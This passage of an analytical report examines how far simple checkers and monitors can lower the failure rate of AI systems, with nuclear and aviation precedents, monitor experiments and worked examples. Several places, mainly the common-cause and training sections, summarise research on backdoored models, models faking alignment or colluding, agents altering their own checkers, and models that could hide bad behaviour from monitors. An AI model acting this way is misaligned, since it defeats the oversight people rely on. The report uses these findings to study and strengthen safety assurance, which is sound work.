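| 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

Improving both systems to 10⁻⁴ makes the product a thousand times smaller. This only about halves the bound if C is 10⁻⁵, but lowers it about ninetyfold if C is 10⁻⁷.

Littlewood and Rushby think 10⁻⁷ could be a plausible probability for common-cause failure alone. Two channels that can each shut down a reactor share hardly any machinery, and engineers build the whole safety case around the requirements the channels do share. Littlewood and Rushby chose 10⁻⁵ for C because it must also cover any remaining link between the assessors' beliefs, so most of that figure is a safety margin.

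The method is very pessimistic about mild shared faults. In the earlier example, there was a 10% chance that the requirements had been misunderstood, which would make both systems a hundred times worse, and the pair's average pfd was about 10⁻⁴. If the assessors put that 10% into C, the bound becomes 0.1, about a thousand times too high. The method is useful only to assessors who are almost certain that the systems share no faults.

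Testing can support a low C in principle. A failure of both systems is also a failure of the AI system, so tests of the AI system alone would reveal it. If the AI system handled about 460,000 representative demands without failing, that would show with 99% confidence that common causes make both systems fail at most once in 100,000 demands. But the testers must know the right response to each demand. If they rely on the same mistaken requirement as the developers, they will record the resulting failures as successes.

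### Claim limits

Many assessors set a floor, called a claim limit, instead of estimating C for each system. They will not accept a claimed failure probability below this limit, even if the calculated value is lower. Littlewood and Rushby reported in 2012 that British assessors commonly used a limit of around 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for any system, and that guidance for civil nuclear plants recommended 10⁻⁵ for common-cause faults. Littlewood and Rushby interpret these limits as a judgement that some doubt about the requirements and hazards will always remain. A limit also stops an applicant from using a series of plausible arguments to reduce C until it is too small to account for the dependence it is meant to cover.

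*Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), gives 10⁻⁴ as the lowest probability of failure on demand (pfd) that anyone can justify for a single computer-based safety system with current techniques. ONR's principles require a reliability claim to take account of novelty, relevant experience and uncertainty, and ONR considers software too complex for the traditional methods of assessing reliability. Software faults are also systematic, so two copies of a program that receive the same input will fail together. Adding copies therefore helps much less than it does with hardware that wears out at random. The guide allows for a lower limit if software engineering improves.

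Unless the developer makes a sound case for something better, ONR expects the claimed probability of failure for a computer-based system to be no lower than about 0.3, or three failures in ten demands. That is a far weaker claim than 10⁻⁴. A better claim requires evidence of excellent production and a thorough examination by people independent of the supplier.

The guide also tells inspectors to be wary of combining many small claims. A plant may have several low-grade computer systems, such as ordinary controls, that each reduce the risk a little. The guide says that the combined pfd claimed for all of them in one sequence of faults should be no better than about 0.1. Multiplying the pfds of three such systems at 0.1 each would give 10⁻³, which is a hundred times lower. An AI developer who stacks several weak filters and multiplies their miss rates makes the same kind of claim.

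The guide calls it "an open question" whether anyone can show that two complex computer-based systems are independent enough to multiply their pfds. ONR therefore expects a plant that needs a pfd below 10⁻⁴ to have a simple hardware-based secondary system, as at Sizewell B. An applicant may still propose two different computer-based systems as a special case, with an independent assessment of everything that could make both fail.

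The UK EPR, the reactor design under construction at Hinkley Point C, is an example of this policy at work. During the regulators' review, its developers lowered the reliability claims for the software-based systems and added a non-computerised backup.

Regulators have been less strict about a floor for pairs than Littlewood and Rushby's formula implies. With C at 10⁻⁵, the formula gives Sizewell B a failure probability of about 10⁻⁵, a hundred times the 10⁻⁷ that its safety case needed. ONR's limit of 10⁻⁴ applies to what can be claimed for one computer-based system, but adding a simple enough second system can bring the pair's failure probability well below that.

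ONR is revising the principles behind the guide. It consulted on a draft until 18 September 2026, and ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) gives December 2026 as the expected date of the final version. The draft, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), explains that redundant equipment protects against independent failures, but not against errors in design, software or maintenance, or a large fire or flood. Common-cause failure therefore limits reliability, however many sets of equipment a plant has. The draft principle on common causes sets no numerical limit, but it accepts claims of high reliability only if designers have made the systems different and kept them apart.

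The draft uses the term "programmable safety systems" instead of "computer-based" ones. According to ONR's consultation document (2026), the new term also covers programmable chips. Under the draft, designers who cannot show that one such system is reliable enough may use diverse systems, so that each needs to meet only a weaker target. They must then show that the systems do not share systematic faults, for example because they use different technologies. Unlike the 2023 guide, this principle does not require one of the systems to be free of computers.

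None of these documents sets a separate limit for AI. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a study for the regulator, found the existing principles sound, but in its assessment the guidance would need interpretation before inspectors could apply it to machine learning. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), from the Canadian, British and American regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), gives general advice. It suggests that in many cases the best way to manage the risk may be to pair the AI system with the simplest possible technology, so that the AI's unknown failures cannot cause harm. Since Adelard judges that AI components cannot yet match the reliability of conventional software, a claim better than 10⁻⁴ seems hard to justify.

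Aircraft regulators have expressed a similar doubt without quantifying it. According to Littlewood and Rushby, experts from certification authorities in the Americas and Europe were concerned that no amount of careful development could give enough confidence in the most critical software. They recommended fault tolerance, such as a second, different implementation or a simple design.

### The A340 fuel emergency

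An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London on 8 February 2005 had a common-cause fault. Over Europe, two of its four engines ran out of fuel, although there was plenty in other tanks. The crew found that the tanks feeding the other two engines were also very low, declared an emergency and landed at Amsterdam.

Littlewood and Rushby summarise the official investigation. Two computers control the pumps that move fuel between the tanks. They compare their condition, and the one judged healthier sends its commands to the rest of the aircraft over a data bus, a shared communication line. Both computers had known faults that day, although each still met the minimum standard for flight. The one judged healthier had a fault that stopped it from using the data bus. It worked out the right commands, but they never reached the pumps.

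The warning computer would pass on the separate device's low-fuel alarm only if both fuel computers had failed, so it did not pass the alarm on. The designers may have trusted the fuel computers more because those computers had access to more sensors and could measure fuel levels more accurately.

The mistake was in how the requirements defined a healthy computer. The rule for choosing between the fuel computers did not properly account for whether the chosen one could communicate, and the warning computer used a similar definition of failure. The same mistake therefore disabled both the control of the fuel and the warning about it. The device that measured the fuel worked correctly, but even certainty that it was perfect would not have helped, because its warning had to pass through a computer that relied on the system being checked.

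The investigators recommended that the device always be able to trigger a warning. Littlewood and Rushby would also have monitored a different property, namely whether the fuel was properly distributed among the tanks. This check would have revealed the problem much earlier in the flight. They also think it would rarely cause false alarms, in which case the designers would have had little reason to suppress it.

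### Common causes in AI systems

An AI system and its checker can share a fault in the same ways the A340's computers can, and also in ways that come from how people build AI models.

**Shared perception.** A checker that relies on an AI model to recognise objects will miss whatever that model misses. ONR's 2021 study gives the example of a specially printed T-shirt that can hide its wearer from YOLOv2, a model that finds objects in images. If a car's driving system and its emergency brake both used YOLOv2, the T-shirt could hide a pedestrian from both, even if the braking software was perfect. Conventional systems have the same weakness. Littlewood and Rushby blame a 2008 accident involving an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, on a poor algorithm for rejecting false spikes in data on the aircraft's angle to the airflow. This software had no diverse backup, and they warn that processing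 sensor data can be a single point of failure in an otherwise diverse system.

**A checker written or specified by the same model.** A developer may ask an AI model to write the checker, or the specification that a proof will use. If the model has misunderstood the hazard, it can make the same mistake in its own work and in the checker, and the proof will not reveal it. The evidence for this is experimental. In Ron and colleagues' study, many programs by different AI agents computed the wrong circle from the same specification, and *Verification Mirage* found that models were especially likely to accept their own wrong answers. If assessors put the chance of such a shared misunderstanding at 1 in 1,000, Littlewood and Rushby's method requires them to set C to at least 10⁻³, and even a flawless proof of the checker could not take the bound below that.

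**Shared training data.** Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often give the same wrong answers. This is probably partly because the models learn from similar public data. Faulty data can also have effects that are hard to remove. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) cites two relevant experiments. In one, Hubinger and colleagues gave models a "backdoor" that made them misbehave only when a prompt contained a certain trigger. Three standard kinds of safety training, even in combination, could fail to remove it. In the other, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code and found that the models then misbehaved in many unrelated areas. Neither experiment involved a checker, but if a developer builds the AI system and the checker from the same base model, a backdoor in that model could affect both.

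An event the designers didn't expect can defeat two systems that share no parts. On Flight 903, the violent rolling that put the aircraft in danger also made the monitor blank the displays. A system trained on ordinary driving and a guard written for ordinary driving could both be unprepared for the same rare scene.

If an AI agent can change its checker or the checker's inputs, a failure in the agent can also make the checker fail.

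The three nuclear regulators point out that if several reactors use the same AI system, a single cause could make it fail at all of them. They see this risk even in tools for design and maintenance, where people have time to verify the output, because an unnoticed error could still have serious effects.

### Whether AI safety techniques fail in the same conditions

AI companies often describe their safeguards as defence in depth, meaning that they use several layers of protection so that safety does not depend on any one of them. Dung and Mai give the example of ten techniques that each fail with a probability of 0.1. The probability that all ten fail is 10⁻¹⁰ if their failures are independent, but 0.1 if they always fail together.

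A small common cause is enough to remove most of the benefit. Suppose each of the ten techniques still fails 10% of the time, but one percentage point of this comes from a cause that defeats all ten. All ten then fail together about 1% of the time, a hundred million times as often as if their failures were independent. Adding ten more techniques vulnerable to the same cause would make no noticeable difference.

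Dung and Mai compare seven techniques for building safe AI systems and consider how each would fare under seven conditions:

- Safety costs more than developers are willing to pay.
- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to pretend that they share their developers' aims.
- AI systems collude with each other.
- Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour, as with the insecure code.
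- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Models draw dangerous lessons from safety training when they meet new situations.

Three of the techniques fit easily into current training methods and are cheap enough for companies to use. One rewards a model according to human ratings, another uses a second model's ratings, and the third trains a strong model under a weaker supervisor. All three are exposed to the same five conditions and differ only on collusion, which Dung and Mai consider irrelevant to human ratings.

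Two other techniques, debate and representation engineering, complement each other better. In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, which may expose a model that is only pretending to be safe. Representation engineering changes the internal activity that researchers associate with concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai judge it vulnerable to a model that pretends to be safe but resistant to most of the other failure conditions. The only condition that would clearly undermine both techniques is a model learning something dangerous in training. Nobody has yet shown that developers can combine the two in a leading model.

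These conclusions are judgements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It is also inconsistent in places. In their summary table, they list one technique, in which people split hard tasks into easier ones for weaker models, as safe from deception and collusion, but in the text they say it may be open to both. More importantly, a shared failure condition does not establish how often two techniques fail together. Each may have some chance of failing when models become much more capable, but they may fail on different demands.

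Dung and Mai left out monitoring of finished systems, but they consider it a promising extra layer because it differs so much from the techniques they studied. A conventional guard that keeps an aircraft inside its airspace supports this view because it learns nothing from training data, cannot collude and does not have to judge the AI system's reasoning. The first condition could still apply to it, since a company may decide that the guard costs too much or interrupts too many flights.

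### Can better design lower the floor?

Littlewood and Rushby interpret the limit that C sets in two ways. It may mean that people should be sceptical of claims of extremely low failure rates that depend on a tiny chance of common causes. Or the method may be too crude to assess such claims, because C mixes real shared faults with uncertainty about how the assessors' beliefs are linked.

They take the more optimistic view for a monitor that watches a system in continuous operation. The monitor checks a simple property taken directly from the safety case, while the primary system follows a long list of operating requirements. They consider the two so different that assessors can treat their beliefs about them as independent. C then disappears, which leaves the earlier bound on the rate of missed failures:

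M1 + FA × PB1

Engineers can reduce M1, the rate of failures from shared parts. For the unmanned aircraft and its guard, FA × PB1 was 10⁻⁷ an hour. If the guard and the AI system share a navigation receiver that reports a false position once in a million hours, M1 is 10⁻⁶ and the total is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, eleven times FA × PB1 alone. A separate receiver that uses a different technology could remove most of the increase. Engineers also have established methods for finding shared parts, such as searching for equipment that one local event could damage together.

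Once a pair has reached a fixed floor, the developer gets no credit for a better checker or a second sensor. The floor can also distort a plant's overall risk analysis, which usually relies on best estimates. A research report for ONR found that analysts had too little guidance on best estimates for software, and that software failures could "artificially dominate" the results. According to ONR's 2023 guide, a best estimate of 10⁻⁴ with 50% confidence takes about 7,000 failure-free tests, compared with the 46,000 needed for 99% confidence.

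The main argument for keeping a floor is that engineers can remove only the common causes they find. Before the A340 incident, an analyst could easily have assigned a low value to M1, because the aircraft had two fuel computers and a separate device to measure the fuel, and the authorities had certified it. Littlewood and Rushby dismiss the A340 as a counterexample because its fuel system was an unsuitable design, but they were writing after the incident, when the flaw in the rule was known.

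Tests also cannot confirm the values of C that developers would like to claim, since confirming a C of 10⁻⁷ would take about 46 million failure-free demands. Values too low to test in practice have to be supported by argument, and the people who make the argument usually benefit from a low value.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if assessors split C into parts. They can lower the part for sensors, power supplies and computers when engineers have separated these and tested the result. The part for misunderstood hazards and requirements should have a floor that depends on the hazard. A requirement to stay inside a block of airspace leaves little to misunderstand, so 10⁻⁵ may be reasonable or even pessimistic for an airspace guard. Two experts may disagree about what counts as dangerous medical advice, so even 10⁻³ would be hard to justify for a checker of such advice.

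## What a simple checker can check in an AI system

Even a faultless checker protects only against violations of the property it checks. Suppose an AI system gives medical advice, and a checker compares every dose the system recommends with the maximum for that drug. The checker is short enough to verify completely, and it could stop every dose above that maximum. It would still let through a wrong diagnosis, or a normal dose of a drug the patient is allergic to.

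Littlewood and Rushby's bound on missed failures is M1 + FA × PB1, where FA is the rate at which the primary system violates the checked requirement. Assessors of an AI system usually care about the rate of all its dangerous failures. If FA stands for that rate instead, the bound must also include the out-of-scope fraction, u, which is the share of those failures that a correctly working checker would not prevent.

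Nothing stops the out-of-scope failures, which occur at a rate of FA × u. The others occur at a rate of FA × (1 − u) and get through only if the checker is imperfect. Writing M and PB for M1 and PB1, this gives

missed-failure rate ≤ M + FA × [u + (1 − u) × PB]

This extension is not in Littlewood and Rushby's paper, but it follows from their reasoning. It uses average values, so it assumes that the assessors' doubts about FA, u and PB are unrelated. For a system that faces separate demands, the average pfd replaces FA.

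If u is 5% and PB is 10⁻³, the bracket is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 0.051. The checker then reduces the failure rate by a factor of about 20, not 1,000. The table shows the reduction for other values, ignoring M.

| Out-of-scope fraction (u) | PB = 10⁻² | PB = 10⁻³ | Perfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 times | 1,000 times | no missed failures |
| 0.1% | 91 times | 500 times | 1,000 times |
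| 1% | 50 times | 91 times | 100 times |
| 5% | 17 times | 20 times | 20 times |
| 20% | 4.8 times | 5 times | 5 times |

With u at 5%, a proof that the checker has no faults at all would add almost nothing to a PB of 10⁻³.

Assessors could estimate u by collecting the primary system's dangerous failures and identifying which ones the checker covers. To show with 99% confidence that u is at most 5%, they would need 90 failures, all covered by the checker. They would need about 4,600 to show that u is at most 0.1%. A primary system with a pfd of 10⁻³ would take about 4.6 million demands to produce that many failures. If the primary system and the checker never failed together in those 4.6 million demands, assessors would have shown directly that the pair's pfd is at most 10⁻⁶.

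Only an argument about the hazard can therefore justify a very small u. If an unmanned aircraft is dangerous only when it leaves its airspace, a checker for exactly that has a u close to zero. No similar argument is available for medical advice, because nobody can list all the ways it can be dangerous.

### Inputs, internal state and outputs

Adelard sorts automated monitors by what they observe. An environment monitor checks that the AI system's inputs stay within the conditions it was built for. A health monitor looks for signs of trouble in the system's internal state, and a behaviour monitor compares the system's outputs with limits known to be safe.

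An environment monitor needs a precise definition of the permitted conditions. This is easy for a temperature range but much harder for "suitable lighting" in a photograph. The training data also set unwritten limits, since a model may do badly in conditions that its official operating range includes but its training examples rarely covered.

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs, usually called out-of-distribution detectors, try to find these gaps. Adelard advises against relying heavily on them, mainly for two reasons. Developers have to build them from the training data, so they are as hard to assure as the model itself. They also all depend on the training data matching what the system will meet in operation. It is sometimes easier to change the environment, for example by installing extra lamps and a light sensor.

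Many health monitors use a confidence score. Developers may train a model to produce one with each answer, or they may calculate it from the strength of the output signal or from how much the answer changes when the input changes slightly. In almost all cases, the score depends on the same model whose failures it is supposed to reveal. Adelard calls such scores approximations at best and says that nobody should treat them as probabilities or use them in reliability calculations. A score of 99.9% is therefore not evidence for a pfd of 10⁻³.

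Experiments support this caution. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) tested detectors after every tenth pass through the training data. Small changes in a network could significantly change how well the detector worked while barely affecting the network's accuracy.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) combined several monitors for a system that uses camera images to land an aircraft. A monitor of operating conditions and a detector of unfamiliar images together reduced the paper's measure of remaining hazard from 0.202 to 0.127. But they raised frequent false alarms, and the measure of lost availability rose from zero to 0.275. A third monitor, which flagged images outside the model's competence, did well in one experiment but added almost nothing when the images were corrupted. How much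 each monitor covered depended on the cause of the failures.

Behaviour monitors can be much simpler, because engineers can limit where a vehicle may go, how far a robot arm may reach or how far a valve in a cooling system may open without knowing how the AI system makes its decisions. Tight limits are easy to check, but they remove some of the benefit of using AI. If every output within the limits is safe, a mechanical stop or a cap on the output value is enough, without any failure detection.

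This approach is harder to apply to a system that plans long sequences of actions. Adelard notes that if nobody can tell in advance which sequences are safe, a monitor can only react once the plant enters an unsafe state. Something must then take over, probably a person, because a conventional system usually cannot do the AI system's job.

### Checkers that need machine learning to perceive the world

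Bloomfield and Rushby call a system "assuredly guarded" if engineers can assure its checker by conventional methods, without machine learning. The airspace guard meets this condition. They call a system "unassuredly guarded" if its checker depends on machine learning, usually to perceive its surroundings.

A checker that keeps a car away from pedestrians usually belongs to the second group. Its rule for a safe distance can be conventional, verified code, but the code applies that rule to a map of the surroundings built by a neural network. If the network misses a pedestrian, the planned route will pass the check. A checker with its own network would not automatically share this mistake, but nobody could claim that the second network is probably perfect. PB is therefore close to one, and the checker barely improves the bound.

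*Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) considers strong assurance feasible for a simple emergency brake with radar in narrow conditions, such as forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph. Many kinds of accident fall outside those conditions. A US study sorted 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories. Tests by the American Automobile Association found that current emergency brakes are somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but do nothing about sideways collisions at intersections. San Francisco has also reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews, which a collision detector would not prevent.

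Bloomfield and Rushby also give the opposite view. Many different events can lead to an accident, but in the last second before it a car can do little except brake or swerve. A checker that always chose the right response would not need to recognise what had caused the danger.

One proposal is to fit a car with several conventional guards, each for a narrow situation such as highway driving or city traffic, and a selector that activates the right one. The selector might need machine learning, but its task would be much simpler than driving. Designers can also simplify the driving task, for example by running an autonomous shuttle bus on its own isolated track, where it does not need to recognise other traffic.

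### Trusting the architecture or the model

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that developers should aim for "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI". They would treat the model as an untrusted component and rely on the system around it for safety, because nobody understands the model well enough to know how it will fail.

Bloomfield and Rushby also doubt that better models will have far fewer serious failures. Suppose one system has 100 faults that each cause a failure once in 100 million demands, and another has 100,000 faults that each cause a failure once in 100 billion demands. Both systems fail about once in a million demands. After a billion demands, the first system's developers will have seen practically all its faults, while the second system's developers will have seen only 1%. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the failures of AI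 models to resemble the second case, which they take from the safety engineer Philip Koopman, so repairing each fault as it appears would achieve little.

Developers often build safeguards into the model itself, through training or instructions. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that these can help, but the safeguards rely on the same perception and picture of the world as the behaviour they are meant to control. Bloomfield and Rushby worry that as models improve, developers will depend on internal safeguards and remove the external ones.

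The opposing view is that developers can justify confidence in the model itself by training, testing and examining it carefully. The formula partly supports this view, because when out-of-scope failures dominate, the missed-failure rate is roughly FA × u, and developers can lower it only by widening the check or improving the primary system. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves say it is hard to specify or check for a correct answer from a general-purpose language model. Some harm also comes from a model doing exactly what a malicious user asks.

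Developers can use both approaches. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends that monitoring use different techniques from training, because monitoring is mainly meant to catch the failures that training did not remove.

Proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI" aim to prove that an AI system's behaviour is safe within a mathematical model of the world. Bloomfield and Rushby consider them speculative, and note that formal methods can verify small neural networks but not ones as large as those that matter here. The AI-written proofs of 2026 have not removed this limit, because they concern conventional programs. Even a successful proof would cover only the hazards in its specification and world model, so it would have an out-of-scope fraction too.

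The case for pairing a complex AI system with a simple checker is strongest where enforcing a physical limit prevents most of the danger. A simple checker helps much less with open-ended advice, where most of the safety has to come from the model or from people.

### When checking is easier than producing

Plans, schedules, engineering designs and software can also be easier to check than to produce, as proofs are, if a conventional tool can analyse or simulate them.

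Adelard argues that such uses may be justifiable even if the AI system fails most of the time, since it needs to produce only one good design among many bad ones. This is true if the check covers everything that could be wrong, but less so if it leaves something out. Suppose that 90% of an AI system's designs are dangerous, and that a checker works without fault but rejects only 99% of the dangerous ones because its check is incomplete. For every 1,000 designs, the checker passes 100 good ones and nine dangerous ones, so about 8% of the accepted designs are dangerous. If only 10% of the AI system's designs were dangerous, about 0.1% of the accepted designs would be.

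Repeated attempts add to this risk. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a method in which a language model turns informal requirements into a formal specification and a verification tool looks for problems. The model receives any counterexample the tool finds and tries again until the result passes. Each attempt is another chance to produce a result that passes but isn't what people wanted.

The tool also has limits. A simulator built for ordinary aircraft may give wrong results for an asymmetrical one. Some outputs, such as a strategy for a real conflict, have no reliable method of analysis. An explanation does not help much if the reader lacks the expertise to check it, as most patients would with advice from an "AI doctor".

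### When one run is not enough

Some safety properties concern more than one run of a system. Suppose an assistant serves two customers and gives the first one a plausible address. The reply alone doesn't show whether that address belongs to the second customer. The same problem arises in detecting whether a model behaves differently when it is observed, or whether it agrees with users only because they stated an opinion.

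Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gives a limit on what any monitor can achieve from a single transcript. Let P₀ be the distribution of transcripts from clean runs and P₁ the distribution from runs with a violation. A monitor's balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the clean runs it approves and the violations it blocks. If A is the set of transcripts it approves, then

balanced accuracy = ½ + ½ × [P₀(A) − P₁(A)] ≤ ½ + ½ × TV

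TV, the total variation distance, is the largest value of the difference in brackets over all sets A. It is zero when clean and violating runs produce the same distribution of transcripts, and one when they have no transcripts in common. At zero, no monitor can do better than random guessing.

Xu tested nine language models as monitors, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. In the easiest cases, the leaked value was of the wrong kind, such as a blood type in place of a delivery address. A 20-line program that checked whether the value belonged in that field was right every time, while the language models averaged 60.9%. Adding a one-sentence instruction to check for the right kind of value raised the average of seven of the models from 59% to 84%. These models are no longer the strongest, but the result shows that a short program can beat a more complex monitor when someone has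 worked out what to check.

When clean and leaking replies looked alike, a monitor needed a second run to tell them apart. Language models that were asked only to imagine the second run averaged 50.4%. Running the request again with the other customer's data changed, and giving the models a rule for comparing the two replies, raised the average to 90.0%. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a similar test for bias, in which the system repeats a decision with the person's race or gender changed and someone compares the results.

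The results also depend on how much the monitors compare. When Xu's monitors compared only the detail the customer had asked for, they caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail and 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply, and they flagged 0.9% of clean runs. When they compared everything, they caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere, but flagged 75.7% of clean runs because replies vary for harmless reasons.

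A limit on the probability of harm is also a property of many runs. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) is about shields, which are checkers that use a model of the environment to block unsafe actions. If harm must never happen, a shield can both guarantee this within its model and never interfere with an agent that is already safe. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can do both if the probability of harm must only stay below some limit.

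The proof uses an example in which the limit on the probability of harm is 50% and an agent is sent at random, with equal probability, into one of two rooms. Each room offers a safe action and one that always causes harm. An agent that would choose the harmful action in only one room causes harm half the time, which is within the limit, while an agent that would choose it in both always causes harm. A shield that observes the agent in one room cannot determine what it would have done in the other. If the shield allows the harmful action in both rooms, it lets the second agent exceed the limit, but if it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with an agent that meets the limit.

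### Detection rates for language-model agents

Many monitors for language-model agents apply rules people have written. For example, a rule might say that a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Such a rule is simple to check, but a monitor that waits for a violation may act too late.

In *ProbGuard*, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026) try to predict violations instead. People first choose the facts that matter, such as whether the stove is on and where the robot is. The monitor then learns from recorded runs how often one combination of these facts leads to another, and intervenes when the estimated chance of staying safe falls below a threshold. It still can't account for a danger that depends on a fact nobody chose.

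In a simulated home, an agent without a monitor behaved unsafely 41% of the time and completed 59% of its tasks. A monitor that stopped the agent whenever its estimated chance of staying safe fell below 90% reduced unsafe behaviour to 2.6%, about a sixteenth of the original rate, but the agent then completed only 10% of its tasks. When the monitor instead warned the agent and let it make a new plan, the agent behaved unsafely 14% of the time, about a third of the original rate, and completed 48% of its tasks.

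The same method flagged every violation in seven simulated driving scenarios before it happened, but some warnings came too late to be useful. At a threshold of 30% there were no false alarms, but in one scenario the warning came 0.01 seconds before the violation. At 70% that warning came 15 seconds ahead, but every safe drive also set off an alarm. A detection rate is therefore of little use unless it counts only warnings that leave time to act.

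An agent can also write its own checks. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) tested monitors for programs written by self-improving agents, after developers had made changes that caused the programs to fail. On 111 failures from changes the agents had not been shown, the programs' own checks missed 59%. Monitors that the agents wrote on request missed 30%, or 24% if the agents first saw examples of failures. A general monitor missed 3%. The examples helped most with the changes they illustrated, cutting the miss rate for those from 18% to 4%.

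A learned monitor that is known to miss failures has a PB of one, so the formula gives it no credit. Assessors can instead replace the whole bracket with the measured share of failures that the monitor misses. A monitor that misses 17%, as Anthropic's two-stage check on Claude Code's actions does, reduces the rate of dangerous actions about sixfold. A 3% miss rate would reduce it about 33-fold. But Popov and Strigini showed that this share is specific to the primary system and the mix of demands, so it may not hold after the next update.

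### When the primary system improves

The out-of-scope fraction, u, has the same weakness. The original product bound holds for any distribution of the primary system's failures, because it assumes that an imperfect checker catches none of them and a perfect checker catches all of them. Once some failures are out of scope, training can change u.

Suppose an AI system has a pfd of 10⁻³, u is 5% and PB is 10⁻³, so the pair's pfd is at most 5.1 × 10⁻⁵. The developers then train the system on the failures that the checker has flagged, which removes nine tenths of the in-scope failures and none of the others. The AI system's own pfd falls to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, almost seven times lower, but u rises to 34% and the pair's pfd is still about 5.0 × 10⁻⁵. The pair is almost no safer, although its users will have fewer interruptions.

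Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated a car with a learned controller and a separate safety monitor that could trigger emergency action. They found that training that made the controller's own behaviour safer could make the monitor less effective and the car as a whole less safe, as Popov and Strigini's model had allowed.

Guan, Zhang and colleagues observed a milder version of this effect in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026). They trained a simulated robot to place a cube in a tray, while a fixed vision-language model, which interprets images, judged whether it had succeeded. Over 20 training runs, the success rate rose from 66.8% to 97.0%. The judge sometimes accepted failures in which the robot was still holding the cube above the bottom of the tray, but these fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of all attempts. The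 robot and judge together were therefore clearly better than before.

But total failures fell 11-fold, while failures the judge accepted fell less than sixfold, so the accepted share doubled from about 15% to 30%. In the remaining failures, the cube was more often below the tray's rim, which could hide the gap under the cube. Multiplying the judge's initial miss rate by the robot's new failure rate would have predicted half as many misses as there were.

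Nobody had trained the robot to fool the judge, since the training used only successes that the simulator had confirmed. Google DeepMind's paper describes a more direct route, in which developers choose between versions of a model partly by how often a monitor raises an alarm, and so could accidentally pick one that hides its bad behaviour better. According to the paper, this effect will probably be minor in practice.

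Training can also make a system easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) trained models so that their written reasoning would reveal more about what they were going to do. On three safety benchmarks, this improved the predictions of two monitors that read the reasoning and of a probe that measured the model's internal activity. Unsafe behaviour fell on two of the benchmarks and stayed about the same on the third. However, these were learned monitors, and clearer reasoning does not help a conventional checker that compares a dose with a maximum.

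Training can change u, so assessors would have to estimate it again after every update, and this becomes harder as the AI system improves. At a pfd of 10⁻³, collecting the 90 failures needed to support a u of 5% takes about 90,000 demands. At 10⁻⁴ it takes about 900,000, and the developer may release another version before the test is finished.

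## Three worked failure-rate claims for an AI system with a checker

The bound on missed failures is M + FA × [u + (1 − u) × PB], where M is the rate of failures from shared causes, FA is the primary system's rate of dangerous failures, u is the out-of-scope fraction and PB is the probability that the checker is imperfect. How much each input matters depends on the application, as the examples of a drone, a self-driving car and a computer-checked proof show.

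Engineers have measured few of these inputs, so most of the values in the examples are illustrative. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), written for the UK's nuclear regulator, lists research topics that include how much monitors and guards can reduce risk. It also leaves failure frequency out of its risk table because it can be hard to estimate for AI systems and may change when developers retrain them.

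### Case 1: a drone kept inside its airspace

An AI system flies an unmanned aircraft, and conventional navigation and guidance systems keep it inside a permitted block of airspace. A failure is an exit from the airspace. With the values below, the bound is 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ exits per hour.

| Input | Value | Basis | Bound if this input is halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| FA: exits the AI system would cause without a checker | 10⁻⁴ per hour | Illustrative, but testable | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
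| PB: the checker is imperfect | 10⁻³ | Expert judgement | 1.15 × 10⁻⁶ |
| u: exits a working checker could not prevent | 0.1% | Illustrative | 1.15 × 10⁻⁶ |
| M: exits caused by a shared navigation receiver | 10⁻⁶ per hour | Illustrative | 0.7 × 10⁻⁶ |

About 46,000 hours of representative flight without an attempted exit would support the value of FA with 99% confidence. A hundred drones could fly that in less than three weeks. Littlewood and Rushby call the value of PB modest and plausible for a monitor of this kind.

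The shared receiver accounts for more than four fifths of the bound, so halving M lowers the bound far more than halving any other input. If a second receiver with a different technology reduced M to 10⁻⁸, the bound would fall to 2.1 × 10⁻⁷. Halving the AI system's own failure rate would then have the largest effect, nearly halving the bound.

The value of u depends on how early the checker acts. A drone flying straight at the boundary at 20 metres per second covers 20 metres if the handover takes one second. If it then banks at 30 degrees, it needs about 70 more metres to turn parallel to the boundary. A checker that acts only when the drone is 50 metres away will therefore fail to prevent the exit, even though it detects the danger correctly. Wind and errors in the measured position add to the distance needed.

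The main standard for such designs, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021), addresses this problem. It describes run-time assurance, which means limiting what an untrusted function can do in operation instead of showing in advance that the function is correct. The designer sets bounds that the aircraft must never cross and a stricter threshold at which the monitor acts. A situation counts as covered only if the monitor can detect the problem and the recovery function can correct it. In the formula, u is the share of dangerous failures that are not covered.

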